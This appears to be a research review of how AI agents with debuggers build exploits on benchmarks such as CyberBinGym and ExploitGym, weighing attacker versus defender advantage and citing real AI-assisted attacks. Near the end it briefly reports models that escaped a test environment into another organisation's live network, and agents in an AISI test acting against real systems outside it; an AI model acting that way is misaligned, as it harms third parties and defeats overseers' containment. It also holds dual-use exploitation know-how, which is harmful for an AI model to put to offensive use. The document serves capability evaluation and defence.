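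Frequent debugger use is a poor sign of an agent's skill. In the CyberBinGym tests on compiled programs, Wijayadi and colleagues counted 8,432 GDB commands from the agent using Kimi K3, 4,509 from the one using GPT-5.6 and 922 from the one using Claude Opus 5. The Kimi agent produced no working exploits, while the GPT agent produced 20 and the Claude agent produced 6.

Weaker models seem to benefit more when they are given the information instead of having to gather it. *DDBench* (2026) tests agents on failures in distributed systems, which are programs spread over several machines. Adding debugging information to a description of the symptoms raised the success rate of the four weakest models by 24.2 points on average, and that of the four strongest by 17.7. The strong models reduced their token use more, by 44.5% compared with 25.2% for the weak ones. The weak models also had more room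 to improve, which may partly explain their larger gain in success rate. Still, the formula predicts this pattern if supplying the information directly raises u for every model, because the remaining difference then comes from p.

In order of date, the results show little or no benefit for GPT-4o, a large one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none for GPT-6.1 Sol. They can't be read as a single trend, because the tasks changed along with the models. Yuan and colleagues also tested their agents on short programming exercises, where the debugger made no difference even to o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025 that scored 95.2% with and without it. The lack of benefit for Sol may therefore be due as much to the short programs as to the model. Daxerer and colleagues warn against applying their results to large projects, where the relevant state may not fit in the model's context.

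### Facts that reading cannot supply

Whether the hypothesis also holds for exploits depends on how many of the necessary facts a model can infer. A model can infer some of them from the source code and build settings, such as the size of an object, the order of its fields and the checks an input must pass. A strong model may need a debugger only to confirm these.

The state of the allocator is much harder to infer. A model could in principle work out where each object is from the full list of earlier allocations and frees, but a real program may make many thousands of these before it reaches the flaw, and some allocators deliberately randomise their choices. On much simpler programs, the best model in the prediction test got a third of the questions about intermediate values wrong. An agent would be unwise to rely on prediction here, because a single wrong value can ruin a heap exploit.

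Live addresses and stack canaries are random, so neither better reasoning nor a debugger on a local copy can reveal the target's values. In one CyberBinGym task, the agent found that the service created a new canary for each connection, so the agent couldn't work out the value through repeated guesses.

Timing is hard to infer from source code too, and Pu and colleagues found that GDB rarely helped K-REPRO's agents with race conditions.

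A stripped binary is a compiled program without the names and other information that help people read it. An agent has to reconstruct the program's types and structure with tools that make mistakes. Wijayadi and colleagues point out that reading such code usually suggests more possible behaviours than the program has, so the agent must run it to find out which ones are real. A debugger is also harder to replace here because the agent can't add a print statement to the source and rebuild.

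In two attempts at kernel exploits, a debugger helped one agent but was not enough for the other. Jang and colleagues describe an agent that had relied on a misleading source for the location of a kernel symbol. It checked the location with GDB, corrected the exploit and obtained its address leak. Another agent, on a different leak task, also had a debugger. It reached the flaw and worked out part of the allocator's behaviour, but it needed a better idea of what to put in the freed memory. It kept using unsuitable kinds of object, which either failed the kernel's checks or revealed nothing it could turn into an address, until it ran out of its 200 tool calls.

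Better reasoning can make a debugger more valuable for building an exploit chain. Suppose a chain needs four facts that a model can infer and a fifth that it has to observe. A model that infers each of the four correctly half the time gets them all right in 6% of attempts (0.5⁴), while one that is right 95% of the time does so in 81% (0.95⁴). Both always fail without the fifth fact, so a debugger that always supplied it would raise the first model's success rate from 0 to 6% and the second's from 0 to 81%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't correct them, so the real difference would be smaller.

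The available results are consistent with this. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 exploited 5 of 20 targets with maximum reasoning and none with reasoning off. In ExploitBench, models with identical debuggers reached very different stages. But every agent in these comparisons had a debugger, so the results don't show how much a debugger matters to a model that reasons well. Measuring that would require testing a strong and a weak model, each with and without a debugger, on the same exploit tasks.

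## How far do fully equipped agents get against real software?

Even without such an experiment, benchmarks that allow runtime tools show how far agents can get. Two large benchmarks from 2026, CyberBinGym and ExploitGym, require working exploits for real programs. CyberBinGym gives agents debuggers but no source code. ExploitGym gives them the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, but they have to find or install their own analysis tools.

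### Attacking programs without their source code

Software updates usually reach users as compiled programs, so anyone can compare the old version with the new one to find what the update fixed. Wijayadi and colleagues published CyberBinGym in November 2026 to test whether agents can use that comparison to build an exploit. Each of its 100 tasks contains a vulnerable program and its fixed version, both stripped of symbols. The programs come from 53 open-source projects, including image decoders, network software and cryptography libraries, and a typical one has about 2,800 functions. The agent gets no description of the flaw and no input that triggers it.

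The agents worked in two linked environments. One contained both versions of the program with GDB, Valgrind and strace. The other had Ghidra and Radare2 for analysing the compiled code. A separate container ran the vulnerable version as a network service and held a secret that an agent could read only by running commands there.

A triggering input counted if it caused a sanitizer error in the old version but no failure in the repaired one. The agents could not see the sanitizer builds used for this check. An exploit counted if the agent retrieved the secret and a manual check of the logs found no cheating. The exploit could use any flaw in the old version, including one the update had not repaired.

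| Agent | Triggered the flaw | Exploited the program | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in Codex | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 | $38 | 5.8 hours |

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 triggered almost the same number of flaws, but GPT-5.6 produced more than three times as many exploits. Some of the flaws that were triggered but not exploited may be impossible to exploit, so the researchers also compared the agents on only the 22 tasks that at least one agent had exploited. On these, GPT-5.6 stopped at a crash twice, Claude 13 times and Kimi 17 times. Selecting tasks this way favors GPT-5.6, which exploited 20 of the 22, but the results show that Claude and Kimi often reached a valid crash in an exploitable program and failed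 to produce an exploit.

GPT-5.6's success varied considerably by type of flaw. It exploited 8 of the 15 programs with invalid-pointer errors but only 4 of the 40 with spatial errors. It triggered all ten flaws in which a program releases memory incorrectly but exploited only one. It also did better on the most complex tasks (11 of 40) than on the simplest (3 of 20). Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that a larger program may give an attacker more to use after a crash, though the groups are too small to settle this.

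### How the agents combined reading and running

All three agents compared the two versions of the program. GPT-5.6 mostly used a tool that matches functions between two compiled programs. Claude and Kimi more often compared the disassembled code after removing the addresses, which differ for reasons unrelated to the repair. The agents used the comparison to guess what the update had repaired, then ran the program to test the guess, typically with GDB, Valgrind or strace.

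In a task based on a networking library, GPT-5.6 noticed while reading the code that the repaired version set a pointer that the old version left unchanged. This suggested that the old version might keep using an outdated pointer, so the agent wrote a sequence of network messages intended to cause this. Before building the exploit, it used the GDB debugger to confirm that the program had reused the memory and that the messages could control data the program would later act on.

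All three agents had the same debugger and crashed Apache Arrow, a library for handling large tables of data, in the same way. Claude decided that the flaw only allowed reading memory. Kimi found that the flaw could corrupt memory, but believed it could not corrupt any useful object. Only GPT-5.6 kept changing its input until the flaw overwrote a small part of the heap without stopping the program. It then experimented with the heap layout and used the debugger to work out which object the overwrite had damaged and when the program would next use it.

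Claude did something similar in a task based on GnuPG, an encryption program. The sanitizer had classified the flaw as a read of freed memory, which sounds fairly harmless. Claude followed how that memory was freed and reused, found that the flaw could also cause a write, and developed that write into a working exploit. An agent relying only on the crash report would have underestimated the flaw.

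Running a program more often was not enough by itself to produce an exploit. On 34 tasks, GPT-5.6 used AFL, which generates large numbers of inputs and keeps those that reach new code. It exploited six of these programs (18%), compared with 14 of the other 66 (21%). This doesn't show that AFL was useless, since GPT-5.6 may have used it on harder tasks. But AFL finds crashes, which GPT-5.6 rarely lacked.

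Agents also lost time on ideas that a simple runtime check might have ruled out. In a task based on Poppler, a PDF display library, Kimi pursued a bug in the font-handling code and eventually concluded that ordinary files never reached that code. With a breakpoint there, Kimi might have suspected this much earlier. It had access to GDB and used it more than any other agent.

### What helped GPT-5.6

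Wijayadi and colleagues varied several conditions, though never the debugger. Two of the comparisons used the same 20 tasks.

| GPT-5.6 on 20 tasks | Triggered | Exploited | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions of the program, maximum reasoning | 18 | 5 | $31 |
| Old version only, maximum reasoning | 11 | 2 | $37 |
| Both versions, no reasoning | 6 | 0 | $2 |

With the repaired version of the program, GPT-5.6's exploit rate rose from 10% to 25%. The repaired version helps the agent locate the flaw and check that an input crashes only the old version. In 17 of the 26 successful runs by GPT-5.6 and Claude in the main test, comparing the two versions pointed directly to the flaw the agent exploited. In seven others, the comparison only influenced the search, for example when the agent judged the repaired flaw too weak and looked for a better one. GPT-5.6 classified these runs, and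 20 of the 26 were its own.

The rise from two exploits to five is weak evidence. Even if the five included both of the original two, chance alone would produce a split that uneven 25% of the time (exact McNemar test). The rise in triggering inputs from 11 to 18 is more convincing, since that probability is between 2% and 7%, depending on how the results overlap. With maximum reasoning, the probability is 6% for the rise in exploits and well under 1% for the rise in triggering inputs. Tool timeouts also hampered at least one of the runs without reasoning.

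Repeated runs are another reason for caution. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6 three times on 20 tasks, the average run exploited 11.7% of the tasks, and the three runs together exploited 25%. If these were the same 20 tasks, the run with five exploits was unusually good, since an average run would have produced about 2.3, hardly more than GPT-5.6 produced without the repaired version.

Descriptions of the vulnerability helped little. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 built 10 exploits with them and 12 without, while Kimi built one with them and none without. A description can direct an agent to the right part of the program, but it does not show what the agent can do with the damage the vulnerability causes.

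### Starting from a known crash

ExploitGym agents start much further along because they are given extra information. The benchmark shares 41 vulnerabilities with CyberBinGym. ExploitGym agents retrieved the secret for 18 of them, while the three CyberBinGym agents retrieved it for nine, all among those 18. The extra information probably accounts for part of the difference, but the two benchmarks also differ in their environments and scoring.

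Wang and colleagues released ExploitGym in May 2026 with 898 tasks, of which 520 involve ordinary user programs, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, build instructions, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. In the main test, each agent had two hours per task, with mitigations off. A run succeeded if the agent retrieved a secret by running unauthorised code and an AI judge confirmed that it had used the assigned flaw.

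Wang and colleagues gave the agents no tools designed for analysing vulnerabilities or writing exploits, and they suggest that such tools might raise the scores. The agents could still get a debugger, because they could install packages from Ubuntu's software repositories, which include GDB.

The first number in each table cell is how many tasks the model solved with mitigations off. The second is how many of those it solved again with mitigations restored.

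| Model | User programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
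| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

With mitigations off, Mythos Preview solved about a fifth each of the user-program and V8 tasks, but only 6% of the kernel tasks. The three strongest models solved about the same share of V8 tasks as user-program tasks, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder.

The models ran under slightly different conditions. Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file, and Claude Opus 4.7 ran below its highest reasoning setting because it tended to stop early. It still spent an average of only 14 minutes per task, often because it concluded that the flaw was not exploitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently did the same. Some low scores therefore reflect models giving up early, as in ExploitBench.

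Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times, but the table omits 69 and 90 of these attacks, respectively, because they used a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. In a few runs, it decided that the assigned flaw was hopeless and searched the rest of the program, sometimes by generating test inputs automatically. The table's totals are the right ones for judging how serious a particular flaw is, but the full totals better reflect what the agents could do to a program through any flaw. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on the full totals.

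The AI judges seem reliable enough for this distinction. On 58 runs that human experts had classified, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times. Both times the Claude judge was wrong, it had accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. Mythos Preview's total of 157 may be slightly too high, because only the Claude judge assessed its runs.

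### Longer runs and kernel debugging

Wang and colleagues also gave two models six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 15 successes in the first 30 minutes and almost none after that. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours and had not clearly plateaued by the end. Going by the published overlaps, 190 tasks were solved by at least one model within two hours, and the longer runs raised this to 239. The two-hour results therefore understate what the strongest model could do.

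The kernel tasks were hard partly because all running processes share the kernel's heap, so other activity disturbs its layout. Many of the flaws also depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and an exploit for one kernel version or configuration may fail on another. Wang and colleagues describe debugging as "severely constrained". Observing a running kernel requires a special setup, and a crash leaves little information.

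It is unclear how many more kernel tasks the agents would have solved with better debugging. K-REPRO's agents did about as well without GDB, although they only had to trigger the flaw. With a debugger and Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved most of Jang and colleagues' Linux tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 solved one of 193 in ExploitGym. But ExploitGym requires the whole exploit chain rather than a single primitive, and that difference probably matters more.

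### From a debug-only crash to code execution

One published success by GPT-5.4 shows how a runtime observation can change an agent's plan. The flaw was in one of V8's just-in-time compilers and became known in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The five-line input supplied to trigger the flaw failed an internal check that exists only in debug builds, which are versions of V8 made for developers.

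The agent ran this input on the ordinary build and got only a harmless error message. The input caused no memory damage, so the agent could not simply extend it. It returned to the cause of the flaw and found that the type of object mattered but the particular value in the supplied input did not. It then wrote a new input that made the ordinary build read past the end of an object, and confirmed this by examining the neighbouring memory.

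The agent next tried to read the secret file directly on the remote target. This failed, so it needed a full exploit chain. It leaked addresses from the heap, built a primitive for reading memory at any address, and used it to locate the program's standard library. It then took control of execution and retrieved the secret.

The agent did not need a debugger to see the harmless error or the failed file access. It had to run the program, notice that the result differed from what it expected, and change its approach. This fits the earlier evidence that basic feedback from execution accounts for much of the benefit of runtime information. The later stages depended on the contents of memory, which the agent could read with the primitives it had built.

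### When the mitigations return

GPT-5.4's exploit stopped working when Wang and colleagues restored address randomisation and V8's sandbox, and most other exploits in ExploitGym failed too. Mythos Preview again solved 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved before, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120, and the four weakest models solved none of their 38. Mythos Preview retained nearly half of its V8 successes but less than a quarter of its successes on user programs. Published ways out of V8's sandbox, some of which the agents used, may partly explain the difference.

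CyberBinGym shows a similar fall. Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and rebuilt them with stack canaries, full address randomisation and other standard protections. GPT-5.6 still triggered 15 of the flaws but exploited only two of the programs. Both exploits corrupted data that the new protections do not guard. In one, the agent worked out the memory layout from addresses that the program printed in its diagnostic messages. An agent attacking a service that keeps such messages private would not see those addresses.

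The fall from 20 exploits to two exaggerates the effect of the protections, because GPT-5.6 often failed to repeat its own successes. Its success rates over three runs on 20 tasks imply that it exploited two programs twice and three programs once. Comparing each of those seven successes with the other two runs on the same program gives 14 comparisons, and the exploit recurred in only 4 of them, or 29%. At that rate, rerunning the 20 tasks it had originally exploited, without new protections, would have produced about six exploits. Six against two may be the fairer comparison, although the estimate rests on only seven successful attacks.

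ExploitGym's figures have the same weakness, because Wang and colleagues restored the mitigations only on tasks that a model had already solved. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of 157 tasks, which is also 29%. Its attacks may have been more repeatable than GPT-5.6's in CyberBinGym, but without a rerun under the original conditions, it is unknown how much of the decline the mitigations caused. The mitigations' effect on the weaker models is much clearer. Those models succeeded on none of their 38 tasks, and the chance of that would have been about two in a million if they had also repeated 29% of their exploits.

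### Results from late 2026

By September 2026, the best models were producing exploits much more reliably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports code execution in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench. In May, Mythos Preview needed six attempts at each vulnerability to achieve code execution on about half of them.

The change is even clearer in Anthropic's Firefox test, which uses the browser's JavaScript engine without its usual sandbox. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Claude Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. Because the model is given a set of known crashes and has to pick one it can exploit, many of the 245 exploits could rest on the same few flaws.

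Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is much harder because the model has to find its own flaw in fully patched open-source software. Mythos 5.1 found at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same as its predecessors. It gained control of execution on only 17 of roughly 830 targets, up from 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5. Here too, recent progress has been in exploitation. But when the model can't choose from a set of known crashes, it still finds crashes far more often than it gains control of execution.

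OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. GPT-5.5 had 120 successes in May, or 13%, although the time limits and the set of tasks may have differed. In tests led by human experts, OpenAI also found that Astra could build complete exploit chains from previously unknown flaws. One chain started when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Another gave an ordinary user full administrator rights on a hardened operating system.

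Irregular, an outside firm, got less far with Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, and the browser engine that Astra exploited in these tests had its sandbox switched off. The results may differ because OpenAI's experts gave the model more time or guidance, or because the two testers mean different things by "hardened". Neither account describes the protections in enough detail to tell.

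The tests also differ in how much they disclose about the tools.

| Test | What the model starts with | Tools described |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, run by Anthropic | Known flaw and its patch | The benchmark's standard harness, which includes GDB and pwndbg |
| Firefox test, run by Anthropic | Known crashes | The JavaScript engine in a container; no debugger named |
| OSS-Fuzz test, run by Anthropic | An entry point into patched software | No debugger named |
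| Browser and operating-system tests, run by OpenAI | Hardened targets | None |
| Real-software challenges, run by Irregular | A goal, such as gaining access | None |

The models may still have had a debugger in the last four tests, but the results can't show whether they used or needed one.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart included ExploitBench in their assessment of Kimi K3, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An intruder may not need to corrupt any program's memory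 to break into a network, so this test gives little indication of how much a debugger contributes.

AISI has also tightened its controls on agents' internet access. In one earlier test, it gave agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs they acted against real systems outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October with the tighter controls. An agent with open internet access can look up documentation and download tools during a run, so scores from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

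## Do these tools favour attackers or defenders?

The runtime evidence that helped agents build exploits is also useful for repairing software. In the Apache Arrow task, GPT-5.6 used a debugger to work out which object a heap overflow had damaged. An attacker needs this information to build the next step of a chain, and a maintainer can use it to judge how serious the flaw is and where to fix it.

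### One observation, two uses

A working exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is severe, whereas a crash report can make a dangerous flaw look mild, as the sanitizer's report did for GnuPG. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, links the model's low number of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, which confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine minor flaws into serious exploits, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

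A failed attempt is much weaker evidence. Claude and Kimi both underestimated the Apache Arrow flaw, and a maintainer who trusted either would have given it too low a priority.

Debuggers also help defenders find a flaw's cause, and DebugHarness repaired more bugs with its debugging tools than without them. After a repair, developers can run the input that triggered the flaw on the old and new versions to check that only the old one fails. An attacker can run the same test to confirm that an input reaches the flaw the patch removed.

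### The attacker's case

A patch shows attackers where to look, and CyberBinGym's agents did better when they could compare the old program with the repaired one. Meanwhile, many users have not yet installed the patch. Wijayadi and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. Almost two months after its disclosure in 2014, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were still vulnerable. Heartbleed was unusually famous, so obscure flaws may well last longer. Tenable, a security company, interprets Verizon's 2026 breach report as showing that organisations now take longer to patch flaws that attackers already exploit.

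Wijayadi and colleagues write that an expert traditionally needed days or weeks to build an exploit from a compiled patch. Agents can work much faster. At GPT-5.6's average time and cost in CyberBinGym, each working exploit took about ten hours and $140, including the failed attempts. That is cheap next to the $10,000 that Lee and Brumley say Google offers for the first working exploit of each V8 flaw in ExploitBench, although V8 is a harder target, so the two figures don't measure the same work.

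GPT-5.6's 20% success rate is also useful to an attacker who can try several flaws and needs only one to work. Suppose an outdated device has ten known flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and an agent has an independent 20% chance of exploiting each. Its chance of exploiting at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Mitigations reduce this sharply. If only GPT-5.6's two exploits of hardened programs counted as successes, its rate across all 100 tasks would be 2%, and its chance of exploiting at least one of the ten flaws would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%.

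Attackers can also reuse a working exploit across teams, so only the team that builds it needs a debugger or the skill to use one. Google reports that Chinese-linked espionage groups have become good at sharing exploits among otherwise separate teams, which has shortened the time between disclosure and mass exploitation.

### The defender's case

Developers start with more information than attackers because they have the source code, symbols, sanitizer builds and test suites. They can also legally test their own systems as hard as they like. A patch removes the flaw for everyone who installs it, so it also blocks exploits of it that the developers have never seen.

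Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. In its first update on the project, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before.

According to Security Point Break (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in April 2026 that defenders still had the advantage because AI was better at finding and patching flaws than at exploiting them. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has since weakened this argument. But Mythos 5.1's results in the OSS-Fuzz test suggest that it still partly holds when a model has to find a flaw on its own.

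Epoch AI's review suggests that exploitation was already improving quickly in the spring. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in model credits, so much of the increase may reflect more searching.

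### Who lacks visibility now?

Defenders can already see most of what their programs do, so an agent with a debugger mainly saves them work. What attackers gain depends on how the developer distributes the software.

| Software | What an outsider can study in a debugger | What the developer has in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source program | The same source code and test builds as the developer | Private bug reports and control of the official version |
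| Commercial program installed by customers | A compiled copy, usually without symbols | Source code, symbols and sanitizer builds |
| Online service | Usually nothing | The code and the live system |

Better runtime tools probably help attackers most when the target is a commercial program, because a debugger recovers some of the information that compilation removed. With an online service, the tools help the operator, who can also update every copy at once.

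Defenders and attackers also spend their time on different steps. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write and test a repair, and get users to install it. A debugger can speed up all of these steps except installation, which often takes longest. An attacker who starts from a patch has to understand the flaw and build the exploit, and runtime information can help with both. The tools therefore seem likely to favour defenders before a patch is released and attackers while users are still installing it. No experiment has tested this directly, and the clearest measured benefit of a debugger so far is in repairing flaws.

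### More vulnerabilities, few of them exploited

If agents had already given attackers a large advantage, the number of exploited vulnerabilities should have risen sharply. The number of recorded vulnerabilities has. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the year's total of CVEs, the entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, had passed 100,000.

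The security firm VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that time (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The ratio had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and fell because publication grew faster than exploitation. Compared with the previous six months, new CVEs rose by 45% and newly exploited vulnerabilities by 10%.

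The evidence on how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities is mixed. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%, and the number exploited within 31 days held steady at about 200. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after publication, so the figures for recent vulnerabilities will grow.

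Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI, or 1.3%, and concluded that these were no more likely to be exploited than others. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The comparison is also uneven, because the 495 exploited vulnerabilities include some published in earlier years, while the AI discoveries are presumably recent and have had less time to attract attackers. More importantly, the 1.3% figure is about vulnerabilities discovered with AI and doesn't measure how often attackers used AI to build exploits.

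Google's count shows a larger increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Greig (2026) reports for the news site The Record that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google's totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two evidently use different criteria.

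Google attributes the increase mainly to N-day vulnerabilities, and its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches than to search for new flaws. Their example is a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's software that a research company's AI agent discovered. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, now recommends patching the most urgent flaws within three days, according to Garrity.

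Many exploited flaws also differ from those in the debugger experiments. Content management systems, which run websites, accounted for a third of the vulnerabilities in Garrity's count, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. These plugins are mostly written in PHP, which manages memory automatically, so an attacker rarely needs an address leak or a view of the heap.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

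Finding many vulnerabilities may not give defenders an equally large advantage if few are fixed, as with Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them.

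Comparing 217 with 37,966 makes the project look worse than it was, because maintainers can fix only what someone has reported to them. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard describes the 37,966 as candidates, most of which no outside expert has reviewed.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
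| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |

The last row includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, some of which may be false positives. The 217 fixes are 4.3% of the reported findings.

Even 217 is probably too low. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings when the ledger listed 202. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed 629 as patched, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is 12% of the reported findings. The higher count suggests that the 15 extra fixes reflected slow record-keeping more than slow repair. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

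Still, nearly nine in ten reported findings had no confirmed patch. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported, so the average presumably leaves out the slowest cases.

Poor reports add to the delay. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and rated six as low-severity vulnerabilities. The other nine were awaiting assessment. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Testing whether a flaw is exploitable is one of the more promising defensive uses of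 runtime tools, because it could narrow that gap and save maintainers' time.

### Documented attacks

By November 2026, there was direct evidence that attackers were using agents to build exploits. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attackers' framework, identified by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, that exploited patched flaws without human input. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the framework built its exploits from security patches, which is essentially the task that CyberBinGym sets. *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch* (Inside IT, 2026) calls this the first fully automatic case Google had observed.

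In another case that month, suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images, and gain full control of a university server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The developer did not know about the flaw, and no patched release was available at the time. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that CISA has since listed the flaw as exploited.

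Other attackers use models as assistants. Zafran, a security company, cites Google's finding that APT45, a group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state-backed and criminal groups are also adopting multi-agent systems to speed up intrusions.

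These cases show that attackers can use agents successfully, but they don't show how often the agents fail or whether a debugger helped. MONAI Label is written mainly in Python, so the attack on it may not have involved corrupted memory.

The most relevant recent exploit chain came from researchers at the security firm XBOW, who used a public OpenAI model to help build it. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the work took six days and combined three Chrome flaws, all now fixed by Google, to run code on Windows. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a different kind of incident, in July, in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. The intrusion was real, but it began as a test and is not evidence of criminal or state use.

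Published exploit code is a poor guide to what attackers can do. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a prominent vulnerability becomes public. The most common reason for rejecting a GitHub repository was that it contained no exploit code.

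### From a laboratory exploit to an attack

Benchmarks remove much of an attacker's uncertainty about the target. ExploitBench gives the agent the source code of the exact vulnerable version, nine ready-made builds of the vulnerable and repaired program, and the settings the grader will use to run it. Lee and Brumley also froze every supporting library at its original date, because a library change can alter how a vulnerability behaves or break an exploit.

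A real attacker may not know which build a target runs. If an exploit works 80% of the time on the build its author studied and fails on every other, and a quarter of targets run that build, it will succeed on 20% of targets. A debugger can help the attacker adapt the exploit to other builds, but only if the attacker can get copies of them.

Failed attempts also matter more in a real attack than in ExploitBench, where an agent keeps credit for a capability even if a later submission fails to reproduce it. Repeated crashes on a live server may alert its owner, who can block the attacker or install the patch. This gives attackers another reason to use a debugger, since they can make most of their mistakes on a private copy.

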